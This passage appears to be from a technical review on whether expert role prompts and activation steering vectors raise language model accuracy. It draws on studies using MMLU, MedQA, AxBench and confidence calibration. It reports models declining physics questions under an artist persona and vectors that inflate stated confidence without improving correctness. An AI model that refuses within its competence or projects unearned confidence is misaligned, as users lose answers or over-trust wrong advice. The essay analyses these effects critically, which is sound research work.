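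In the results table, Qwen shows no loss in the two areas that had real expert prompts. Its whole drop comes from the two areas with the "helpful" stand-in, although the text describes losses in all four. Removing Llama's default system prompt, without adding any role, lowered its score by 4.4 points. So at least part of the apparent damage from expertise probably comes from changing the text before a forced-choice question.

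The effect of length also does not hold for a current model. Kassis tested profiles about thirty times as long as the longest prompts in this study, and they lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score by about half a point.

Small models can also do badly on medical exams when given expert prompts. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a prompt to respond as a practising physician did worst of the prompt styles tested across five models and three sets of clinical questions. The score of Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, fell from 48.0% to 26.5% on MedQA. The lower score is close to guessing, which again suggests that the prompt disrupted how the model answered rather than shifting its medical judgement.

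A role can also make a model decline to answer. In *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, Kang, Yu and Kim (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be an artist and gave it college physics questions. Accuracy fell from 54% to 28%, and the model declined about 40% of the questions, giving reasons such as that its expertise was in creativity. The physics knowledge was still in the weights, but the role prompt hid it, which is evidently much easier than adding an ability. GPT-4o mini almost never declined, and scored 85.2% as an artist against 89.9% by default.

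### Where matched experts helped

The main evidence for expert prompts used to come from specialised subjects. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 162 roles on seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and ranked the roles by average accuracy on MMLU. Using no role ranked first over the whole exam, but expert roles moved up the ranking as the questions narrowed to their own field. In law, computer science and psychology, at least one expert role from the field scored higher than using no role.

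This result was fragile. The psychologist role ranked first on psychology questions, but the technology roles ranked about 23rd on average in computer science, slightly behind the default. On health questions, the default ranked first, the best health role ranked fourth, and the eleven health roles ranked 59th on average. Choosing a sensible role in advance could easily have lowered accuracy, even though choosing the best role after seeing the scores would have shown a gain in three subjects.

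Kang and colleagues also found small gains. A "biologist" prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score on college biology from 72.2% to 75.3%, but "physicist" raised it to 75.1%, so the gain wasn't specific to biologists. On GPT-3.5, "chemist" raised the chemistry score by 2.2 points, while "physicist" raised it by 3.8 points and lowered the physics score by 3.7. On GPT-4o mini, the prompt naming the matching expert scored slightly below the default in all three sciences. Each test had only 100 to 144 questions.

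The largest gain has the same weakness. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that role prompts raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by an average of 10.4 percentage points across ten roles. A "professor" prompt gave the biggest improvement, 12.8 points, but most of that gain came with any role. The paper interprets the role as a nudge to answer more carefully. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points, and other models' accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

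The most careful positive evidence comes from *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks, covering 21,575 questions in fields such as law, health, chemistry and mathematics. Each task had one fixed expert persona, and another model also wrote three personas for each question, ranging from general to specific. For a question about ancient Crete, these might be experts in history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

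The prompts helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Fixed experts and broad ones had no significant effect overall, which agrees with the Wharton result. Narrower experts raised accuracy significantly, and each step in specialisation added about 0.8 points. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks with experts of medium detail and got worse on none. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks with the narrowest experts, twice as many as it improved on.

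So the design of the prompt matters, and a null result for broad labels doesn't rule out every expert prompt. But the gains are small and may not come from the expert role. A model with 27 billion parameters wrote the narrow labels after reading each question, so a label like "expert in Minoan civilisation" contains a hint about the question's topic. "The ceiling function is relevant here" might work as well as "You are an expert in properties of the ceiling function". Testing the same hint without the expert role would settle this.

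Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and found no loss close to the 22-point average loss on MMLU. They read the answer from the model's written response instead of from letter probabilities. The exams and prompts also differ, but the scoring method probably accounts for much of the gap.

They also measured the effect of details that shouldn't matter. Telling a model that its name was Gustavo, or that its favourite colour was green, sometimes lowered accuracy, in the worst case by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the lowest-scoring of several names or colours, so it exaggerates the typical effect. But it shows how much a single wording can change a result, so a study that tests only one expert prompt provides little evidence about expertise.

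### Correctness in written answers

An exam could miss a benefit that only appears when a model writes at length. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, law, finance and other fields to GPT-4o mini and had another model mark the answers out of five. The accuracy mark was 4.05 by default, 4.05 with a generic expert prompt, and about 4.0 with two methods that picked a specialist role for each question. Marks for depth of expertise rose with the generic prompt and with both specialist methods.

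Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found larger changes with newer models. They took real user requests that assigned the model a role and ran each one with and without the role. A judge model scored every answer against the same checklist. Scores for factual correctness rose in seven of eight models, by 4.5 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and 9.1 in the largest Qwen3.5 model, and fell by 4.6 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is the best recent evidence that a role can improve content, but there was no answer key, and a fuller answer is more likely to satisfy a checklist.

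All eight models also became worse at following explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Compliance fell by 17 to 30 points, and a program measured it, so the judge's preferences did not affect the result. Exams usually tell the model to end with a line such as "Answer: B", so an expert prompt that weakens compliance with such instructions would lower the model's score even if its knowledge stayed the same.

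### Reasoning, worked examples and source material

An expert label is a request to do something well, with no help in doing it. Other prompts give the model information or change how it works through the question. These prompts have very different effects on accuracy, though people often discuss them together as "prompting".

Telling a model to reason before answering changes its computation, because it can build on its own intermediate steps. This instruction let the models that Calderon and colleagues tested recover many stored facts they could not recall directly. No expert prompt has given a current model nearly as large a gain on an exam.

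This gain is harder to measure in reasoning models, because they reason whether or not the prompt asks them to. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes one model whose accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as training taught it to write out intermediate steps. Telling such a model to "think step by step" may therefore add little.

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) addresses this by comparing step-by-step reasoning with two baselines in 29 open models. One baseline is an instruction to give only the final answer, which a model may ignore. The other starts the answer for the model and stops it after 16 tokens, leaving almost no room to reason. Each result is an average over 24 prompt templates. The models that gain most from step-by-step prompts under one baseline may not gain most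 under the other. A steering study that compares a vector with the model's default behavior has the same problem if the default already includes some reasoning.

Step-by-step prompts can also lower accuracy. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), they reduced the accuracy of medical models by 5.7% compared with direct answers. Choosing the option letter with the highest probability was more accurate than any prompt tested, scoring 51.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 64.5% with a 27-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of predictions. When predictions depend this much on option order, a gain of two or three points from a prompt or a steering vector means little unless it holds across several orderings.

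Worked examples show the model what a good solution looks like and how to present it. According to the engineers' overview, examples with written-out reasoning helped most on problems with several steps, and helped only slightly or hurt performance on one-step arithmetic. Those results come from older models without built-in reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how much examples help today's models. Examples can also help by correcting a bias, as they did in Villuri and colleagues' logic task.

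Kassis notes that a separate 2026 benchmark, *SkillsBench*, found higher pass rates when models received curated procedures for the specific task. A profession profile also contains procedures, but only a small part of it applies to any one question.

Source material can supply facts that the model may lack, which an expert label cannot do. Its value depends on whether it contains the answer. In a test cited in the engineers' overview, a model with access to a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of world leaders for 2016 but 4% for 2018. Incomplete material can be worse than none. When Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the first half of the supporting text for medical questions, accuracy was lower than with no text at all. Cutting from the end instead preserved 97% of the accuracy achieved with the full text.

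### A fair prompt baseline for steering

These results suggest that an expert prompt is a useful control for style in steering studies, but a poor measure of what prompting can achieve. It makes the model sound like a specialist but usually leaves exam accuracy about the same. If steering with a vector scores two points higher than prompting with "You are an experienced physician", the gain over the unprompted model may be only those two points, or less if the prompt lowered accuracy.

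A strong baseline should at least let the model reason, with the same token limit as the steered version, and state the answer format clearly. The researcher should try several wordings and choose between them on questions separate from the test, just as a careful study chooses a vector's layer and strength. Comparing the best of dozens of steering settings with a single untested prompt gives steering an unfair advantage.

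The prompt should also draw on the data used to build the vector. If a researcher builds a vector from correct and incorrect clinical reasoning, the prompt can include some of that reasoning as worked examples. But source material supplies new knowledge, so a study of latent ability should either leave it out or give it to both the prompted and the steered model.

The comparison should include repeated sampling when the budget allows. Liu's majority vote over ten attempts gained several points on MedQA without any expert prompt or vector. A vector that achieved the same gain in one attempt would still be useful because it would need only a tenth as many answers. The most informative test adds the vector to the strongest prompt, since any gain there is beyond what prompting alone achieved.

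## Whether steered models sound like experts

Many steering studies ask a judge, usually another language model, to rate how well a text expresses a role, a trait or a style. These ratings don't measure correctness, so an answer that tells the patient with the cough to stay on lisinopril could still get full marks for sounding like a physician. They do show that steering most easily changes how a model sounds. A vector can make some models sound more like a given professional, though usually no more than a role prompt does. It can also make a model sound far more certain without making it right more often.

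### Six occupations on two models

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran the most careful test of occupational vectors. Their six roles included a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor, a cashier and an athlete. The lawyer and the law professor share a subject, so a vector that carried only legal vocabulary could not separate the two roles.

The researchers used the same 90 questions for every role, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the fields of the other roles. They averaged the difference between activations with the role prompt and with the default prompt, giving the two groups of questions equal weight.

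They tested each vector by adding it while the model wrote its answer, at a strength chosen on separate questions. An answer counted as a success only if the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored it three out of three for the role and at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 1.0 (temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token).

| Condition | All answers | Role's own field | Other fields |
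| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 9 | 19 | 7 |
| Vector | 32 | 56 | 27 |
| Role prompt | 35 | 80 | 26 |
| Role prompt and vector | 42 | 80 | 35 |

The vector alone raised success by 22.8 percentage points. A random vector of the same size raised it by 2.4 points, which is within the noise, so the gain depends on the vector's direction.

The researchers scored every steered answer against all six roles' rubrics to check whether the vector had only made the writing better in a general way that pleases a judge. Success rose by 24.7 points more on the intended role's rubric than on the average of the other five. A judge asked to guess the role was right for 37% of steered answers, compared with 17% of unsteered ones, about the rate expected from random guessing among six roles.

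Steering did not beat the role prompt. On questions inside the role's field, which matter most for a claim about expertise, the prompt led by 24 points. The two were almost equal over all answers, but five sixths of the questions came from outside the field. At lower temperatures, the prompt also led overall, by 8.5 to 10.9 points.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector gained 7.0 points at temperature zero and nothing measurable at higher temperatures, and it trailed the prompt by about 20 points at every temperature. Part of the prompt's advantage came from answers that named the role outright ("As a corporate M&A lawyer"), which about a quarter of the prompted Llama answers did and no steered answer did. On questions from other fields, the judge's rate of recognising the role was 31.6 points higher for prompted answers than for steered ones. Excluding questions where an answer named its role reduced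 the gap to 10.3 points.

Combining the steering vector with the prompt scored 5.0 to 7.8 points higher than the prompt alone in the five settings where answers stayed coherent. On Qwen at temperature 1.0, the whole gain came from questions outside the role's field, where the prompt had left more room for improvement. The share of answers below the coherence threshold rose from 3.1% to 9.8%. Over 30-turn conversations, the combined method lost its lead over the prompt alone on Qwen.

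All these scores depend on one judge model. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers by hand. Among the pairs where the researcher had a preference, the judge model agreed on 78%. Nobody checked whether the lawyer's legal advice was correct.

### Why a stable vector can barely steer

The Llama result is surprising because its vectors were consistent for each role and distinct between roles. The researchers extracted each vector 30 times, and the repeats pointed in nearly the same direction, with average cosine similarities above 0.9. Every repeat was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. Even the lawyer and law professor vectors were 37 degrees apart.

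These checks establish that the vector reliably captures how the role prompt changes the activations at one layer. They don't show that this change causes the model to speak in the role. The vector reproduces only part of the prompt's effect, because the prompt also changes activations at other layers and its words stay in the context, where later tokens can attend to them.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation and didn't find one. They used the same method to build a vector for answering in French. It produced clean, coherent French in 77% of Qwen's answers, so the code worked. On Llama, every strength that shifted the language enough also made the answers incoherent. They also tried 103 combinations of layer and strength on Llama, and none raised the average role score above the unsteered level. On Qwen, 37 of 70 combinations did.

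Other researchers have steered Llama-3.1-8B toward personality traits with good results, so the problem may lie in this particular setup. One possible cause is the contrast with a neutral default, since successful studies have often contrasted a trait with its opposite.

Researchers also disagree about whether a vector's geometry predicts its effect. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on Llama-2 when the classes were better separated. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.05). The two results may not conflict, because Braun and colleagues divided the distance between the classes by their spread, and Bas and Novak apparently did not. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that separation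 predicts reliability. For now, good separation between the classes used to build a physician vector is weak evidence that adding the vector will have any effect.

### Personality traits and public figures

In their study of 50 behaviours, also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak also asked which kinds of behaviour steer well. They built each vector from 200 examples, half showing the behaviour and half showing its opposite or a neutral response, and added it at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly each answer expressed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The prompting column is for the same Llama model.

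| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

"Doctor" was among the worst cases, at roughly 40 to 60 points below prompting.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change dispositions, such as agreeableness, but cannot supply learned facts, such as Marie Curie's discovery of radium. Their data don't establish this. If they are right, a physician vector could give a model a doctor's manner but no added medical knowledge.

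The main problem is that the judge scored resemblance rather than factual accuracy. The study doesn't report whether steered answers contained fewer true statements about Curie's life than prompted ones. The model scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted, so its weights presumably already held a fair amount of information about them. A low resemblance score leaves open whether a vector can bring out that knowledge.

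Some behaviours that need no knowledge also steered badly. Writing in capital letters requires no facts, but steering often pushed it below the baseline. Bas and Novak count the vocabulary of a pirate, one of the persona archetypes, as knowledge, though it is almost purely surface style. If steering handled style well and failed only on facts, both behaviours should have been easy to steer.

The choice of layer could explain some of the failures. Layer 15 is about halfway through the model, possibly after the layers that retrieve facts about a named person. When the name "Marie Curie" is in the prompt, every layer processes it. Bas and Novak tested no other layer and say that different behaviours may need steering at different depths.

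Steering also made the answers worse in general. Their average relevance to the question was 44.0 out of 100, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and their coherence was 49.3, against about 88. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20, so many runs may have been well past the best setting. An off-topic answer won't sound much like Curie, whatever the vector contains. The loss of relevance also makes the three-point lead on personality traits less impressive.

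A better test would hold coherence fixed and ask factual questions about Curie with known answers. Until someone runs it, the safer conclusion is that steering with one vector at one middle layer is a poor way to make a model impersonate a specific person or profession.

### Steering against prompting on AxBench

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, penalizes incoherent answers better than a plain trait score does. The model has to work a given concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A judge gives separate marks from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence, instruction-following and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so it is zero if any mark is zero. A vector that fills the text with medical words but ignores the instruction therefore scores badly.

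Prompting beat steering in the original AxBench results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still does, although the paper's steering method closes much of the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.16 by default, 0.78 with this method and 0.97 with a short instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, the corresponding scores were 0.17, 0.84 and 1.03. Steering Gemma with the usual extracted vector scored 0.48.

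The method starts with a vector, the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all the concepts. It then looks for directions along which the target's examples vary a lot and the other concepts' examples vary little. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along those directions. The rest is more likely to reflect topic, length or format.

A side experiment by Xenos and colleagues shows that a steering vector can easily pick up the topic of its example texts instead of the intended trait. They built vectors from texts of which about 90% came from one cluster of topics. Without the filtering step, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.85, and its AxBench score fell by 46%. With filtering, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. Expert vectors could have the same problem, because a "physician" vector built by contrasting medical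 requests with general ones has the same kind of topic imbalance by design.

Steering did better than prompting on personality and emotion. On the Big Five personality traits, Llama scored 83.1 out of 100 with steering and 75.2 with prompting, while Qwen3-8B scored 86.3 with steering and 85.8 with prompting. The comparison is somewhat biased towards steering, because the researchers tuned each vector's settings for each concept and compared it with one short instruction.

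Steering also scored highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Two judge models marked whether answers were true and whether they were informative, and the score is the product of the two rates. Llama scored 51.8 by default, 58.7 with a prompt and 80.3 with steering. The gain is large, and of these judged results, this one comes closest to measuring correctness. It may well reflect a latent ability, since a model can repeat a myth that it is able to identify as false. But the vector appears to come from the benchmark's own true and false sentences, so it could also have captured how true answers in that set are phrased. The result doesn't show whether such a vector would help with diagnoses.

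Over 20-turn conversations, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the filtered vector, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the usual extracted vector. The test covered only five concepts, and Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found no clear advantage in persistence for occupational roles.

### Whether people notice

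Human readers notice steering, at least when it changes emotional tone. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 people rated texts from a Llama 3 model steered toward six emotions at eight strengths. They scored each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand.

Between no steering and the highest strength, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86 and the rating for fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Ratings for anger, joy and sadness rose less, and the rating for surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. Steering strength also strongly affected how comprehensible the texts were, and Diallo and colleagues recommend a setting a little under half the maximum they tested.

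Automatic scores mostly matched the readers' judgments, with exceptions. For example, when the researchers steered toward anger, readers saw more anger, but the emotion classifier's scores rose mainly for disgust. Xenos and colleagues also checked their judge against 23 human raters, who ranked five methods in the same order. They left prompting out of that check, so it doesn't show whether people would also prefer prompting on AxBench.

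Diallo and colleagues describe style as a filter that changes the phrasing but not the facts, though they didn't test whether the facts stayed the same. Their readers were also members of the public judging emotions, which most people can recognise. It is harder to judge whether a steered text sounds like a good physician, and a lay reader could easily mistake medical vocabulary for competence.

### Confidence without correctness

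Confidence is the part of an expert's manner that most directly affects whether people follow the advice. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector by comparing activations for high and low stated confidence on the same question, so that difficulty and topic would cancel out. On MMLU questions, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 48.5% by default. Steering could lower this to 18.9% or raise it to 88.3%.

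In these runs the model rated its chance of solving the problem without solving it, so the vector changed only its stated confidence and could not change its accuracy. A vector built only from maths problems also shifted confidence on trivia and general knowledge, so it seems to control a general way of talking rather than anything specific to a subject.

Miao and Ungar also trained linear probes to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly and how much confidence it would express. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this shows only that the probes' directions have no special relationship. Still, it suggests that steering along the confidence direction is a poor way to improve answers.

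Steering a model's confidence may make its answers less accurate. Miao and Ungar report that when the model had to state its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, accuracy fell as steering shifted its confidence further. They give no figures for this effect, so its size is unclear.

Steering a model toward doubt affects its answers to some questions more than others. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports the effect of boosting 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. Answers about probable events became slightly less certain, and stronger boosts made no further difference, while answers about improbable events became less certain with each increase.

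A larger problem is that stated confidence tracks correctness only loosely even without steering. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Four models that answered without reasoning first gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities these models assigned to the option letters separated right answers from wrong ones better, at 62% to 80% on the same measure.

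Stated confidence predicted much better whether the model would later stand by its answer. This also held in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and on expert-level questions. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran built a vector from high and low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the option-letter probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made the model withhold more of its answers. The model had already written its answers, so steering changed only which ones a user would see.

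### What this does to a reader's trust

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 medical questions right, and the share of its answers that readers follow equals its stated confidence. At 48.5% confidence, they would follow about 29 right answers and 19 wrong ones. If a steering vector raises the stated confidence to 88.3% on every question, they would follow about 53 right answers and 35 wrong ones. The model's answers are no more accurate than before, but readers now act on nearly twice as many wrong ones and have no better way to spot them.

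Varying the steering strength by question can make a model's stated confidence a better guide to which answers readers should check. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right on each maths problem, then picked the strength that would make it state that figure as its confidence. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points on Llama, and from 36.0 to 10.7 on a Qwen model. The model solved the problems in a separate, unsteered run, so steering did not increase the number it got right.

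Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, did something similar with ordinary wording such as "I'm not sure". They steered the model only when a detector flagged a likely error, and steered more strongly when its repeated answers disagreed but its wording sounded certain. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B's answers, in per cent, averaged over three sets of trivia questions.

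| Outcome | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| Wrong but hedged | 0 | 3.4 |
| Declined to answer | 19.1 | 27.9 |

Confident errors fell by about ten points, and the model also gave slightly fewer right answers. Most of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. A random vector applied to the flagged questions also helped somewhat. On TriviaQA, it cut confident errors by 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 for the real vector. On the other two sets, the real vector cut them by more than twice as much as the random one.

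Ji and colleagues cite research in which overconfident language led people to rely too heavily on a model's answers. They used a judge model to measure the wording of their steered answers, but did not test how much readers believed those answers. That test is also missing for expert vectors. A direct test would show people steered and unsteered answers of equal accuracy and record which advice they follow.

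## Extracted steering vectors tested on exam questions

Several research groups have tested extracted vectors on exams with answer keys, which can show whether a physician vector helps a model pick losartan for the patient with the cough. Most report gains of between one and eight percentage points. None of these gains passes all five tests of expertise, and most have a simpler explanation, such as luck in choosing the settings, a bias toward certain answers, or a baseline far below what the model can do unsteered. The study with the best controls, on medical licensing questions, found no reliable gain from any of the 29 ways of steering it tried.

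### Role vectors on MMLU

Potertì and colleagues ran the broadest test of vectors for professions. They built 29 role vectors, including nurse, lawyer, geneticist and sheriff, for each of seven open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the vectors on 2,457 MMLU questions in eight fields, using forced-choice scoring. They conclude that role vectors improve performance in the relevant field, and do so more than role prompts, though the comparison with prompts relies on an earlier study's results.

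The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen-7B-Chat, the model reported in detail. Each row covers one field and shows one of that field's role vectors.

| Role vector | Field | Default | α = 1 | α = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | Medicine | 62 | 65 | 62 |
| Lawyer | Law | 54 | 56 | 56 |
| Economist | Economics | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| Chemist | Natural science | 43 | 44 | 45 |
| Software engineer | Engineering and computing | 46 | 50 | 51 |
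| Mathematician | Mathematics | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Politician | Politics | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| Psychologist | Psychology | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Outside engineering and mathematics, the gains are between zero and three points. These are the best results from a large search on the test questions. The researchers report 213 million model runs, which works out to a little over 200 combinations of layer and token position for each model, role and strength. They rejected a direction if removing it from the model improved the score.

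### How much luck can add

A search like this produces gains even if the vectors contain nothing useful. The law test has 200 questions. Suppose a vector has no legal content but disturbs the model enough to flip 20 answers between right and wrong, with each flip equally likely to help or hurt. The average net change is zero, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions. The best of 100 independent settings will land about 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

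$$2.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 11$$

So a researcher who reports only the best setting should expect about 11 extra right answers, or 5.5 percentage points, even from vectors that don't improve legal skill. The reported gain from the lawyer vector is about 4 right answers.

Vectors from neighbouring layers tend to flip many of the same answers, so real settings are not independent, and the best gain expected from luck is smaller. It would be about 7 questions if the 100 settings behaved like ten independent ones, and about 4 if they behaved like three. The law result is therefore about what luck would produce even with only three independent tries.

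The estimate also assumes 20 flips. With five, the lucky gain would be half as large. Still, flipping a tenth of the answers isn't extreme. Two of the edits Liu tested on MedQA flipped 19% and 24% of answers between right and wrong, although the model wrote out its reasoning in those tests, which gives small disturbances more chance to grow.

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) had a similar problem in *Embracing Anisotropy*. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they took 50 questions and subtracted Gemma-2-2B's average activation on the questions it got wrong from its average on those it got right. They tested the resulting vector on 50 other questions in the subject, but didn't set aside separate questions for choosing the steering settings. Instead, they reported the best test accuracy over all the settings they tried.

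Ordinary steering with these vectors raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. Steering only the activation entries that tend to be largest in the subject raised it by 3.1 points, or about one and a half questions per subject on a 50-question test. If each setting flips five answers at random and the researcher picks the best of three independent settings for each subject, the expected gain from chance alone is 3.8 points. Choosing one setting for all 57 subjects would make the expected gain from chance much smaller. The largest gain that Roh and colleagues highlight in medicine, 12 points in clinical knowledge, is six questions.

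Their method may also fail to isolate expertise, because the questions a model gets right differ from the ones it gets wrong in many ways, such as length, topic and difficulty. A vector built from this contrast may mostly capture what an easy question looks like.

### Gains in the wrong subjects

Qwen-7B-Chat's largest gains came in mathematics, where its default score of 24% on four-option questions is no better than guessing. At α = 3, the mathematician and electronics technician vectors both raised the score to 30%, and the chemist and geneticist vectors raised it to 29%. Potertì and colleagues had chosen the settings for the technician, chemist and geneticist vectors on engineering or science questions, so luck in searching for a good mathematics score doesn't fully explain the gains.

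A geneticist's knowledge shouldn't help with algebra, so these vectors probably changed something more general. They may have changed which answer letters the model favors, and that can easily shift a score this close to guessing. Shuffling the answer options would test this.

The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in law. At α = 1, seven vectors each raised the law score by two points. They included the lawyer and bailiff vectors, but also the economist, sheriff and "enthusiast" vectors.

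The researchers also removed each chosen direction from the model's activations at every layer. Removing the financial analyst direction lowered the economics score from 49% to 22% and the medicine score from 62% to 21%, both below the score expected from guessing. If the direction carried financial expertise, economics should have fallen most. The direction seems to have been necessary for answering multiple-choice questions at all. Removing the lawyer direction lowered the law score only from 54% to 52%.

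The researchers also checked whether the vectors represented the intended roles. They asked each model what the symbol "♦" represents, added the vector while it answered, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge whether the answer had moved toward the role. With a chemist vector, for example, Llama-3.1-8B said the symbol stood for a chemical structure. Of all the vectors that improved scores in the role's own field, the judge recognised only 16% as the intended role, ranging from 6% in Qwen-1.8B to 30% in Gemma-2-9B.

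This method can miss concepts that a vector encodes, so the true share may be higher. But a vector that helps with the wrong subjects and doesn't make the model talk about the intended profession is weak evidence of professional expertise, even if it raises the score.

### A medical gain on true-or-false questions

The clearest positive result in medicine comes from *Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?*, published in January 2026. Its system, MEDASSESS-X, has separate vectors for triage, medical literature and advice to patients, and a small classifier picks one for each question. The test has 216 true-or-false questions, and for the generative models the first token counts as the answer. Steering raised accuracy by three to five percentage points in all nine models. Llama-3-8B, for example, rose from 77% to 82%, or about 11 more correct answers.

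This study passes some of the tests that the role vectors fail. Its researchers built the vectors from training questions and chose the strength on validation questions. They also replaced the vectors with random directions, which raised average accuracy only from 78% to 79%, compared with 84% for the full system. So the gain does seem to depend on the direction of the vectors. (The 84% is slightly too high, since the scores listed for the nine models average 82%.)

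A random steering direction is a poor control for a bias toward "True" or "False". MEDASSESS-X builds its vectors by comparing activations on the answer words, close to the model's output. If "True" was the right answer more often than "False" in the examples used, the vector will also push the model toward "True", which a random direction will barely do.

In the paper's equations, the steered activation goes directly to the output matrix. A fixed vector added there can correct a bias, but it can't help the model tell a true medical statement from a false one. Correcting a bias added 31 points in Villuri and colleagues' logic task, so it could easily account for five points here.

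The researchers could check their results by reporting how often each model answered "True" before and after steering, and by testing a vector built only from the difference between the words "True" and "False". The paper also needs checking for errors, since it states that steering makes the models 7% to 9% slower, but its table of running times shows every steered model running faster.

### Vectors borrowed from a specialist model

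A general model may have little medical expertise to extract, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertSteer*, took vectors from specialist models. For medicine, they recorded the activations of a medically trained Llama model on 2,000 medical and 2,000 other examples. They trained a nonlinear classifier to tell the two groups apart and used the direction that most affected its output as the steering vector. They added such vectors to a general model, choosing the strength and number of layers using separate development questions.

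The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in per cent. The "ordinary vector" is a difference of averages extracted from Llama itself.

| Exam | Default | Ordinary vector | ExpertSteer | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 45.6 | 38.9 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU medicine | 61.0 | 55.2 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| MMLU mathematics | 25.5 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 22.5 |
| GSM8K | 86.8 | 55.2 | 88.4 | 80.0 |

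The eight-point gain on MedQA matches fine-tuning, but it is less impressive because the default score understated what the model could do. Liu measured the same model at 64% to 67% on MedQA with a prompt that asked it to reason first, more than ten points above the steered model. Steering and fine-tuning may both have recovered some of the accuracy lost to a poor prompt.

The baselines for other models have the same problem. Gemma-2-2B scored 31.8% on the medical part of MMLU in this study, while Roh and colleagues measured it at 56.5% across all MMLU subjects. The difference in questions is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 25 points.

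The mathematics results also suggest that steering did not transfer expertise. The mathematics specialist model scored 91.6% on GSM8K, where it wrote out its own answers, but only 25.1% on the multiple-choice MMLU questions. Its vector still raised Llama's score on those questions from 25.5% to 32.0%. Because the specialist showed no ability on that exam, the vector more likely changed how Llama chose between the options.

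When the two models' activations have different lengths, ExpertSteer uses a learned encoder to convert the specialist's vector to the right length for the target model. ExpertSteer trains this encoder only to compress the specialist's activations so that a decoder can reconstruct them. Nothing in that training connects the encoder's output to the directions that the target model uses, so a "medical" vector may well point in an arbitrary direction.

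Vectors converted in this way still raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score by 4.4 points in medicine and 5.3 in finance. The obvious control is to pass random vectors through the same encoder and tune them just as carefully. If they can raise scores by as much, the improvement probably has little to do with medical or financial knowledge.

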